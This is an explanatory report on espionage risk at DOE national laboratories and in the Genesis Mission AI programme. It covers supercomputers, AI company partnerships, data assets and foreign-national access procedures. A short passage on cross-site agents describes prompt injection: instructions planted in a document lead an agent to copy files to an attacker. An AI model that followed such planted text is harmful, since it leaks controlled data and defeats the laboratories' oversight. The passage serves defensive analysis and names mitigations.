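# AI Research at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories and the Threat of Foreign Espionage

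## The seventeen laboratories and what their security protects

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories. Some, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as part of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Three of the 17 design the country's nuclear weapons. The rest cover most of the physical sciences and much of biology, with particle accelerators, X-ray sources and some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers. All 17 take part in the Genesis Mission, which the DOE began in November 2025 to link its computers, data and AI models into one research platform. The laboratories admit thousands of people who are not US citizens each year, many of them Chinese, and American officials have worried since the Cold War about what foreign governments learn that way. Congress is now debating whether to bar Chinese nationals altogether, though the laboratories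 already restrict access to parts of their work.

### Who runs the laboratories

The government owns the laboratories but staffs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, as its then director explained (Anderson, in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*). At the other 16, a contractor hires the staff and manages daily operations. Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and the Pacific Northwest laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, traces the arrangement to the Second World War, when many people thought the federal government too rigid to recruit good scientists. Contractors are exempt from many of the government's limits on pay and hiring. For security, this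 means that the person who wants to hire a foreign physicist, or invite one for a month, usually works for the contractor, while the federal government sets the rules on whom to admit.

Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore are the three weapons laboratories. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside DOE. Its duties range from the warhead stockpile to reactors for the Navy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). By Gallo's figures, the three laboratories accounted for half of the about $21.3 billion in federal research money that the 16 contractor-run laboratories spent in fiscal year 2024.

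Their work also depends unusually heavily on computing. The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, so the laboratories have to vouch for the weapons by other means. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes these as computer simulation, now combined with machine learning, and experiments that squeeze plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers check the simulation codes against data from the old underground tests. The codes and data therefore contain much of what the country knows about how its weapons behave.

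The other fourteen laboratories are outside the NNSA. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported that a reorganisation in November 2025 put 13 non-defence laboratories under DOE's Under Secretary for Science. Ten of the fourteen answer to the Office of Science, the country's largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences. Since April 2025, Congress has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three NNSA laboratories, but no such ban covers the other fourteen as a group. The ban exempts permanent residents and can be waived. Ambrose (2024) described the provision shortly before it passed.

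### Three layers of work

Security varies within sites, depending on the information being protected, so the laboratories do not divide into three that keep secrets and fourteen that do not.

Classified work is research that the government has formally designated secret, and only people with a security clearance may see it. Open work is research that scientists intend to publish. Between the two is research that is unclassified but that a laboratory still may not share freely. Even Berkeley Lab, which is not a weapons laboratory, needs this middle category. Its *Sensitive Subjects* counts a subject as sensitive if export control regulations cover it, if DOE's Science and Technology Risk Matrix restricts it, or if it belongs to certain categories of controlled information, such as weaknesses in computer systems or in the energy grid. The Risk Matrix grades unclassified research topics by the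 harm that sharing them could do.

Livermore has all three layers on one site, and its computing centre makes them visible. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides its machines into areas according to what each may hold:

| Computing area | What it may hold | What must stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration zone | Open work, export-controlled information, most controlled unclassified information | Controlled nuclear information, naval propulsion information, anything classified |
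| Restricted zone | All of that, plus unclassified nuclear and naval propulsion information | Anything classified |
| Secure computing facility | Classified information up to Secret Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons design | Anything above that level |

The secure facility is physically isolated from the rest. The two unclassified zones share storage and some other equipment. Most of the unclassified machines are in the collaboration zone.

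That zone exists partly to give foreign nationals access. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory planned it, years before the present ban, it announced that these would include people from countries DOE considers sensitive. The laboratory told users in another bulletin that the change was part of a move towards an "open campus" with easier access from outside. Yet the same zone may hold export-controlled files. A physical gap protects the weapons work, but open and controlled material can share a machine, where protection depends on file permissions, which are easier to get wrong than a physical gap.

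### Why outsiders come in at all

Many visitors to the laboratories come for their user facilities. These are instruments and supercomputers that few universities could afford to build, and outside researchers can apply to use them. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* reports 27 such facilities, with nearly 40,000 users a year. They include five X-ray light sources, whose beams are intense enough to show how atoms are arranged in a material, two neutron sources, five centres for nanoscale science, a genome institute and several computing centres.

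A researcher who wants time on a machine submits a proposal, and reviewers judge its scientific merit. The DOE Office of Science defines a user facility as open to all interested users "without regard to nationality or institutional affiliation", wording that dates from a January 2012 memorandum quoted in a House Science Committee (2012) hearing paper. Users pay nothing if they intend to publish, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost, so the whole system favours openness. The hearing paper credited experiments at user facilities, most of them DOE's, with 23 Nobel Prizes since 1939.

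"Without regard to nationality" covers who may apply and how reviewers choose proposals, but not access to the site. Access requires a separate security review that does consider nationality, and applicants with winning proposals can still fail it.

The laboratories also hire foreigners, because a large share of the people who can do the work were born abroad. Two speakers made this case at a February 2025 hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Senator Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, said that international students earn 60 per cent of computer science doctorates. Geraldine Richmond, a chemist who had been DOE's Under Secretary for Science and Innovation under President Biden, cited National Science Foundation figures showing that 60 per cent of scientists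 and engineers in the United States with doctorates in computer science and mathematics were born abroad. Heinrich also cited Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who worked on the Manhattan Project although they came from Italy and Germany, both wartime enemies.

These figures describe the whole country, not the laboratories, and "foreign-born" includes many people who have since become citizens, whom no nationality rule would affect. People usually cite the figures for a somewhat broader claim than they support, but they do show how small the pool would be without immigration, particularly in the fields that AI research draws on. Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that a collaboration may bring an individual researcher money, data or prestige and still be a bad deal for the government that pays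 for the laboratory. She also warned against "closing our doors", which she said would help only China.

### From secrecy or openness to degrees of risk

The principle that protects open research dates from 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the text of the directive, applies to federally funded work at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because firms and governments ordinarily withhold those results.

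The White House chose classification as the only control on fundamental research. Before awarding a grant or contract, an agency must decide whether the work needs to be classified. Classified work follows the normal secrecy procedures, and only a statute may restrict how researchers carry out or report the rest.

The reasoning drew on a study for the National Academy of Sciences led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, and that universities and open scientific communication were a minor one. Still, the White House noted that Eastern Bloc intelligence services were already interested in federal laboratories, and that the problem might grow as universities, industry and government worked more closely together.

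Critics soon doubted that the protection was as firm as it looked. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The exception for statutes is wide, since it covers export control law.

In *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*, Ison (2026), chief of staff to DOE's Under Secretary for Science, told Congress that the 1985 model no longer suffices. He credited it with helping to build the world's leading research system, but said that "unclassified does not always mean low risk", especially in technologies that rival states have made national priorities. He said China had set out to exploit this gap.

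Ison offered little evidence of his own for that last point and relied on cases that a House committee had collected. His general claim is easier to defend. A published paper contains a result, but someone who works beside its authors also sees the unpublished data, the working code and the failed approaches, perhaps a year or more before the paper appears. A competitor may want all of this even if none of it is secret. Puglisi described China's aim at the laboratories as saving time and money, and unclassified know-how can save both. The 1985 argument still applies, because scientists learn from one another through the same exchanges, and DOE cannot stop competitors from learning this way without losing some of that benefit. Ison himself argued against blanket prohibitions.

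Officials in 1985 had to decide whether a piece of information was secret. In practice, DOE now also considers how sensitive the subject is and who wants access to it, including who employs and funds that person.

### How knowledge leaves

There are at least five ways out of a laboratory, and a safeguard that closes one may leave the others open.

A recruited insider is someone with authorised access to a laboratory whom a foreign government or institution pays or pressures while they work there. The insider may be a foreign postdoctoral researcher or an American with a clearance. Richmond told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that she had received a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work. Foreign governments make such offers systematically through talent recruitment programmes, which pay scientists to bring their expertise to those governments' institutions. Paul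 Dabbar, Under Secretary for Science in the first Trump administration, testified that when he took office DOE policy still allowed laboratory researchers to hold jobs with China at the same time. In 2019 the department began to prohibit participation in talent programmes.

Visitors have less time and usually narrower access, but they can look around, ask questions and make contacts. The risk depends largely on who approves the visit. Dabbar said he had often heard that any laboratory employee could recommend a visitor, and perhaps approve one, so a Chinese employee might bring in a Chinese delegation. This was hearsay, and Heinrich asked him for specific examples.

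Employees who leave are a harder problem, because much of what they take is in their heads. Copying controlled files before leaving can be a crime, but taking another job and doing it well generally is not. Senator Mike Lee, the committee's chairman, said that former DOE researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles, earth-penetrating warheads and submarines. If so, that is serious for the United States whether or not any of them broke a law.

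A joint paper is written to be published, so its text reveals nothing its authors meant to keep secret. The risk lies in what the collaborators share beforehand, such as data, software or advice on a method, and in who the partner is. Ison listed defence-linked research institutions and nominally academic collaborations among the channels China uses.

An attacker in another country can hack into a laboratory's computers and steal files even if the laboratory has never admitted a foreign visitor, so rules about nationality cannot stop computer intrusions. Livermore's physical isolation of its secure facility is the right kind of defence, but it covers only the classified layer.

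### Exposure and loss

Most of the public argument conflates exposure to espionage with loss from it, although the two need different evidence. A laboratory is exposed when someone with a motive or an obligation to pass on its knowledge can reach that knowledge. It has suffered a loss when particular information has gone to a foreign government or institution that should not have had it.

Lee and Dabbar both stressed that Chinese law lets Beijing compel its citizens to hand over information, and Puglisi agreed that the pressure on Chinese nationals in the laboratories could be immense. That is a good reason to think the laboratories are exposed, but it does not show that any particular physicist received such a demand or complied with it. Nor does a count of Chinese visitors or an audit that finds a badly kept access list show that anyone stole anything. Dabbar did allege theft when he told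 the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that Chinese nationals employed at DOE laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them to China to sell. Establishing that claim requires evidence of who took what, and where it went.

Even when a loss is proven, the damage depends on what was taken. A foreign intelligence service might want either a warhead design or a dataset soon to be published, but losing the warhead design would do far more harm.

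The distinction also means that a small number of proven losses does not show the laboratories are safe. Competent spies try not to leave evidence, and governments often keep what they discover secret. Heinrich complained that the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources was publicly discussing a subject it had always taken up in classified session. Some of the best evidence, in either direction, is probably still classified.

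## The laboratories' AI work and what a foreign service would want from it

The laboratories' AI work offers a foreign intelligence service a wide range of targets, including nuclear weapons simulations run on isolated computers, commercial AI models that companies guard closely, and much ordinary science that researchers are eager to publish.

### The machines

DOE's best-known supercomputers are El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. Each exceeds one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, on the test used for the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built all three, El Capitan and Frontier with AMD processors and Aurora with Intel's. DOE is now adding machines designed mainly for AI.

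| Machine | Laboratory | Main purpose | Size or schedule | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | Simulating nuclear weapons | 1.8 exaflops | Yes |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Open science | 1.4 exaflops | No |
| Aurora | Argonne | Open science | 1.0 exaflops | No |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AI for science | Due in 2026 | No |
| Equinox | Argonne | AI for science | 10,000 Nvidia chips, due in 2026 | No |
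| Solstice | Argonne | AI for science | 100,000 Nvidia chips planned | No |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Weapons work | Due 2027–28 | Yes |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Open science and AI | Due 2027–28 | No |

AMD supplies the chips for Lux, and Nvidia and Oracle are Argonne's partners for Equinox and Solstice. HPE will build the two Los Alamos systems around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. The first server was due at Los Alamos for testing in summer 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

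The Department of Energy's *About the Genesis Mission*, a set of slides, puts the combined total for the department's machines much higher, at more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops) on about 230 megawatts of power. That figure counts low-precision arithmetic, which uses numbers with fewer digits. AI models tolerate low precision well, but the Top500 test uses much longer numbers, as most physics simulations do, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

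Computing time is itself worth stealing. A researcher with an approved project on an open machine could secretly run a different calculation for someone else. China would gain little from stolen time for conventional simulation. It recently took the lead in that field by building the most powerful computer of its kind, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Time on the AI machines would be worth more to China because the United States restricts exports of the best AI chips. But a large training run on a shared machine is hard to hide from its operators.

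### How the Genesis Mission works

President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, made the Secretary of Energy responsible for building the platform. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, leads the work, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

Trump gave DOE 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify computers, 120 to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 to review the robotic laboratories. DOE had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

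The American Science and Security Platform, as it is officially known, has six parts:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the software to run them
- simulation, prediction and design tools
- foundation models, meaning large models trained on broad data, for individual scientific fields
- datasets, some open and some belonging to the government or to companies
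- robotic laboratories and production equipment that AI can direct

These parts form a loop. An agent proposes an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it, a robotic laboratory carries it out, and the models are trained further on the results.

The order's security clauses are short. The Secretary must run the platform in line with classification rules, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. The order requires "uniform and stringent" control of data for outside collaborators, compliance with export controls, and "the highest standards of vetting" for anyone who wants access. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that the order does not refer to any new or existing regulations. The strength of the vetting therefore depends on procedures that DOE writes itself. The order does not exclude any nationality, and it directs officials to look for opportunities to collaborate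 internationally.

DOE published its list in February 2026, with 26 challenges instead of 20. They include cheaper nuclear reactors, fusion, the electricity grid, particle accelerators and microelectronics, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Most grew out of projects the laboratories already had. IFP thought there were far too many and noted that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

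In July the government widened the programme to more than 15 agencies and announced further challenges. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18, from childhood cancer to space data. In one, NNSA and the Pentagon will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Others concern materials for the nuclear arsenal and tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. Cancer researchers and weapons designers will therefore share the programme and, to some extent, its software.

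### The awards and the argument over money

The executive order came with no money. The first large awards followed in December 2025, when DOE announced $320 million, mostly for the laboratories. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, an article for the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, that $40 million of this went to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to researchers. Another $30 million went to Argonne for a consortium to build self-improving scientific models. Some of the competitions for these awards had opened in 2024, so part of the programme was older work that had been renamed.

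A second competition, worth $293 million, drew the largest response to a funding call in DOE's history. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The 342 participating institutions included 157 companies and 142 universities, but only 16 national laboratories.

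In October DOE added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six smaller ones. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the two announcements add up to. The larger awards include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a project on particle physics. University scientists would ordinarily publish most of this work.

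Companies contribute mainly in kind. In October 2026, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Microsoft had earlier promised $60 million, made up of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering help, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price, so these totals probably overstate what the companies are giving up. The government's figure of $5 billion is also hard to interpret, because the government did not say how much of it was new money.

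Critics say that DOE is paying for Genesis by taking money from other research. In *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, a post for a company that helps people find grants, Griffin (2026) reported that nuclear physics grants had fallen 18 per cent in a year, to $196 million. He also wrote that DOE was moving nearly 10 per cent of the Office of Science budget into the new awards. That looks too high, because the $293 million he cites is about 3.5 per cent of the $8.4 billion budget he gives. Gil disputed reports that money was being diverted in a November 2026 interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

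The critics seem to be right about the source of the money. IFP found that most of it came from DOE's regular appropriations and the laboratories' own discretionary research funds, with some from $265 million that Congress had provided for AI in a 2025 budget law. Ordinary grants have continued. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026) describes that call for research as an annual opportunity. But unless the total budget grows, any money Genesis adds to AI has to be taken from other parts of the budget.

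The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview*. A separate $1.2 billion would support Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that this money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects. Gil told Axios that Congress needs to spend more on research and write Genesis into law (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

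The budget may also affect security, though this is more speculative. A scientist whose grant has ended is more likely to consider an offer from abroad, and access rules don't prevent that.

### What AI companies do at the laboratories

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, the clearest example of a commercial model running on a laboratory's own computer. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by research intern Jacob Wentz for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the arrangement. Los Alamos has moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from all three NNSA laboratories can use the models for secret work. They could not safely send the same questions to a public chatbot, because the questions alone might reveal what they were working on.

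Far more scientists use AI for unclassified work. In February 2025, more than 1,000 researchers at nine laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on problems from their own fields. Livermore later made Anthropic's Claude available to its whole staff of about 10,000. DOE is planning for much heavier use. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, sets a goal of serving trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to DOE scientists. Genesis award winners also get access to commercial models through the platform.

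Companies and the NNSA also work together on the risk that a public chatbot might help someone build a nuclear weapon, which has little to do with spies inside the laboratories. NNSA specialists have tested Anthropic's models for this risk since 2024. A company cannot do this testing well alone, because judging whether an answer about weapon design is dangerous requires knowing whether it is correct, and the correct answer may be classified.

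NNSA therefore gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as homework on reactors. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had sorted 96 per cent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests. The tests used invented conversations, and people who want to build a weapon may phrase their questions differently.

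The test results also need protection, because a foreign weapons designer who knew which of a model's answers had alarmed NNSA would have a good idea which were right.

Cooperation gives the laboratories models that they could not afford to train and engineers who know how to use them. Members of the Genesis consortium get access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities in return for their contributions, as IFP explains. At least 24 organisations had signed agreements with DOE by the time IFP wrote. IFP worried that a badly drafted agreement could give away public data and expertise to industry.

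CSIS thinks AI companies want the laboratories' data most, because the companies are running short of good training text and the laboratories can produce measurements that exist nowhere else. This is plausible for specialised models, since a model of fusion plasmas needs data on fusion plasmas. It is much less clear that the same data would improve a general chatbot.

### What there is to take

The assets differ in how easily an outsider could reach them and in whether their owners would have published them anyway.

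| Asset | Where it sits | Who can reach it | Published anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Company data centres and laboratory computers | A few engineers and administrators; ordinary users can only send questions | Open models, yes; commercial and classified models, no |
| Weapons codes and test data | Isolated networks and archives, mainly at the NNSA laboratories | Cleared staff who need them for their work | Almost none |
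| Curated scientific data | Laboratory archives and the American Science Cloud | Project teams and approved outsiders | Much of it, often later |
| Chip and system designs | Chip companies, with some details at partner laboratories | Company engineers and laboratory staff under agreement | Only in outline |
| Research methods | Project teams and their software | Team members and collaborators | Mostly |
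| Staff expertise | People's heads | Colleagues, visitors and later employers | Only in part |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A rival who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. But the copy of OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos is an unlikely target. OpenAI needs the weights on many of its own machines to serve customers, and a thief would probably rather attack those than an isolated network at a weapons laboratory. However, if a laboratory trains a model further on classified data, the new weights may contain secrets that aren't in any company's copy, and the laboratory has to guard them as closely as the data itself.

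Other model weights will be free to everyone. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists an open models initiative, which DOE launched in August 2026. IFP suggested that openness is one of the few good reasons for DOE to build models, since companies already lead in scientific AI. A foreign laboratory could legally download the weights, so DOE has to decide before release whether the training data contained anything sensitive.

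Weapons codes and test data would be the most dangerous losses. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, and neither has acknowledged a nuclear explosion since 1996. China therefore cannot easily produce comparable measurements. With the American data, its designers could check their simulations against real explosions and might also find weaknesses in American warheads.

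One of the 26 challenges could make this material easier to steal. Much of the historical record of nuclear research exists only on paper or film, and DOE wants AI to turn it into searchable datasets that scientists can feed straight into simulations. It plans a secure central archive with access controls throughout, according to Nuclear News. This would be very useful to weapons scientists, some of whom now have to search through boxes for old results. It would also be useful to a thief, because a well-organised database is easier to steal in bulk than paper scattered across several vaults. AI can also combine individually harmless documents into something that ought to be secret.

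Most of the cost of curated scientific data is in the curation. Congress provided $150 million in 2025, largely to clean and prepare scientific data for AI. Zhang reported that Gil told the House Science Committee that DOE would have to work "discipline by discipline and field by field". A rival who copied the finished datasets would save years of this work. Yet the best-known success with such data came from publishing it. Brookhaven National Laboratory began the collection that became the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize. Keeping data like this secret would probably have harmed the United States more than theft. The data most worth protecting is data that scientists have not yet published, that companies have lent, or that has a direct military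 use.

Los Alamos has early Nvidia hardware, performance data and knowledge of what its own work demands, but the full chip designs belong to Nvidia, so the laboratory is not the obvious place to steal them. Its chief architect has said publicly that the partnership with Nvidia concentrated on fast access to memory and on complex applications. Detailed measurements would reveal more, perhaps including something about how the weapons codes work. Some laboratories also design chips. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, leads a Genesis project on microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. Such chips are needed for physics detectors, satellites and missiles, though a rival who obtained a design would still have to manufacture it.

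Research methods include ways of training models on physics, software for coordinating agents, and procedures for running a robotic laboratory. Scientists publish most of these, so a rival who takes them usually gains time. Gil has argued that this time is worth a great deal. He told Congress that AI now speeds up some work by factors of 100 to 10,000, and that an adversary who adopted it faster would be "1,000x better". That does not follow, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. If a calculation takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes it 1,000 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. The Genesis Mission also officially promises a doubling, and a rival who reached that point a year or two earlier would have a real advantage, but a much smaller one than Gil described.

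Expertise also affects how useful the other assets are to a rival. A thief who has a code but not its authors' experience may take months to get it working. Genesis will spread such experience more widely, because Trump also ordered fellowships and apprenticeships that place people at the laboratories to learn the platform. Most of what they learn will be useful to American science even if a few of them later work abroad.

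### How company partners change the risk

Wentz wrote his analysis for CSIS while the American Science Cloud was still a proposal. He argued that partnerships with AI companies change security in three ways, but some of his arguments are much stronger than others.

Wentz's most original claim is that a partnership might discourage some attackers. If Chinese hackers broke into a laboratory computer to steal a company's model, American officials might mistake the theft for an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons and respond much more harshly than they would to ordinary commercial espionage. Attackers who foresee this may stay away. Wentz recognised that the same confusion could lead to a dangerous escalation.

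This kind of deterrence works only if hackers know they are near something nuclear and expect the Americans to identify them. Wentz himself wrote that attribution in cyberspace is difficult. Foreign hackers have also entered laboratory networks before without any publicly known escalation on that scale. An attacker might reasonably conclude that the risk is small, so it would be unwise to rely on this deterrence for protection.

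The argument about weak links is much stronger. If a well-defended laboratory shares a dataset with a less careful company, a thief can steal it from the company. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, which used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets. That shows the method works, though not that anyone has used it to get laboratory data from a partner. The July awards, made after Wentz wrote, brought in 157 companies, whose security surely varies.

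Counting partners exaggerates the danger. A start-up that receives open data on battery materials adds almost nothing to the risk, while one contractor with export-controlled designs may add a lot. A large AI company may also defend a cloud service better than a laboratory would. DOE needs to know what each partner holds and whether the partner protects it as well as the laboratory does.

Wentz also expects AI to strengthen American defences by finding faults in the nuclear stockpile and catching intruders. He pointed to Sandia's projects on detecting threats and supporting decisions in nuclear command, and to Livermore's work on tracking the spread of weapons. The laboratories are working on such defences, but he gave no results to compare with the added risk.

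For the American Science Cloud, he advised checking the identity of every member and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Trump's order requires vetting, in general terms, but does not require that the most sensitive data stay inside the laboratories. Keeping it there may matter more than vetting for unclassified but sensitive data, because vetting people does not protect a file on a partner's badly run server.

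### Agents that work across sites

The laboratories have traditionally relied on separation between sites for security. Each site has its own networks, administrators and list of approved users, so someone who breaks into one does not automatically get into the next. This separation also slows down science, so Genesis is meant to remove much of it.

According to the Department of Energy's fact sheet, the platform will run hundreds of agents at a time on long scientific tasks, in open, restricted and classified environments. DOE can install the same software separately on each system, so the classified and open systems need not be connected. The planners' tasks include securing data at different classification levels. Moving a model from an open system to a classified one is fairly simple, but moving one back is much harder, because someone has to establish that it has not learned anything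 secret, and nobody can check that by reading its billions of parameters.

The greater change is therefore likely to be within unclassified work, where open and controlled files are already on the same machines. Suppose a visiting chemist asks an AI agent to find everything relevant to a new alloy. The agent searches archives at four laboratories, one of which holds export-controlled data on alloys for jet engines. If the agent has broader permissions than the chemist, it may summarise material that the chemist could not have opened. This would involve no break-in, and the logs may show only authorised activity by the agent.

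An attacker could also leave instructions for the agent in a document that it is likely to read. Language models do not reliably distinguish the text they are analysing from instructions they should follow, so the agent might follow the planted instructions and copy files to somewhere the attacker can reach. Someone who steals the credentials of an agent that works at many sites may get into all of them at once.

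A laboratory cannot restrict access to individual facts in a model as it can to individual files in a folder. If engineers train a model on both open and controlled data, the safe course is to treat the whole model as controlled, which makes it less useful to the scientists doing open research for whom it was partly intended. The laboratory could instead train separate models, but that would cost more and leave less data for each.

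Some of these problems have good technical solutions. A laboratory can limit an agent to the permissions of the person it is working for and revoke its access when the task ends. DOE's plans for its nuclear facilities already include approval steps and audit logs, and IFP recommended systems that show different users different parts of the data and models. Software can also record everything an agent does, whereas no one records physicists' private conversations. These records help only if a person or another program examines them in time.

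People, not technology, have to decide who should have the permissions. Suppose Argonne approves a foreign physicist for one project, and an agent working for that physicist asks for data held at Livermore. Livermore's reviewers may never have considered the physicist. DOE has to settle whether one laboratory's approval counts at the others, and which laboratory is responsible if the approval was a mistake.

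## How a laboratory decides which foreign nationals may work on what

DOE has had a standing procedure for admitting foreign nationals since 2004. It approved the current version, Order 142.3C, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, on 31 March 2026. The order applies to employees as well as visitors, and to people who use a laboratory's data or computers remotely.

Contractors run most of the laboratories, so DOE has to write the order into their contracts. The older requirements in a contract stay in force until DOE amends it, which means two laboratories may follow different versions of the order for a while.

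### Whom the order covers

The Department of Energy's *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus as countries of risk. DOE's *Introduction to the Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022) listed all of these except Belarus. DOE also keeps a longer list of sensitive countries, whose nationals go through a lighter review.

Under Order 142.3C, a foreign national counts as a national of a country of risk if they were born there, are a citizen of it, or work for or represent an organisation based there. This includes a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai and a French engineer who works for a Chinese company. If someone has ties to several countries, the laboratory applies the strictest rules that apply to any of them.

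The order does not cover US citizens, even those with a second passport, so a naturalised American born in Shanghai needs no review under it, but permanent residents do. The broad definition makes some sense, because a government can put pressure on people through employers and relatives as well as through citizenship. But birthplace is a crude guide to that pressure, since a Canadian born in China may have left as a baby.

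Some access needs no request. Anyone may attend a public event. Foreign scientists may also receive information that is already public, or that its authors have documented they will publish, unless the subject is sensitive. Members of certain international projects, such as the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, may see the data their project produces, but they must still go through the site's security procedures to visit.

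### From request to approval

A laboratory enters each request in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), a national database that only US citizens may use. The entry lists the information or technology involved, the part of the site, the dates, the reason for the visit and the DOE programme it will advance. The laboratory must also record whether the subject is sensitive.

Researchers from most countries supply a CV. Those from countries of risk complete a longer questionnaire instead, which is new in this version of the order. It asks for:

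- ten years of work history, all education and the names of recent doctoral supervisors
- every published paper with its co-authors, all patents, and the journals the person has reviewed for
- who is paying for the person's work in the United States
- any money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, including through talent recruitment programmes
- any service in that country's military, intelligence or security forces, and any close relatives who work for its government

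Papers and patents are public, so an undisclosed co-author at a Chinese military university would be fairly easy to spot. Answers about money, past service and relatives probably matter more, but they are much harder to check from the United States.

The next step is an indices check, in which DOE's counterintelligence office asks other government agencies whether they hold information about the person. For anyone from a country of risk, the check must be complete before access begins. DOE recommends filing the request at least 45 days ahead. A clean result means the agencies found nothing in their records, which is weak evidence about a 28-year-old they have never had reason to investigate.

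In exceptional or urgent cases, a laboratory may ask to consult counterintelligence officers instead of waiting for the check. The head of the local DOE office and the senior counterintelligence officer must both agree. Laboratories may not use this shortcut to hire someone.

The head of the local DOE office can approve most requests and may delegate this power to the laboratory's director, who may delegate it to other employees. Those employees may not delegate it further. Everyone who approves access must be a US citizen. Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism who are not permanent residents need approval from the Secretary of Energy, the Deputy Secretary or an Under Secretary.

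Counterintelligence officers advise on every request from a country of risk, but they have no veto. If the person who can approve the request disagrees with their assessment, the head of the local DOE office decides. If the disagreement continues, the case can go to headquarters and finally to an Under Secretary. This seems reasonable, since security officers are rarely blamed for research that their objections prevent. It also lets a determined laboratory argue its case at several levels.

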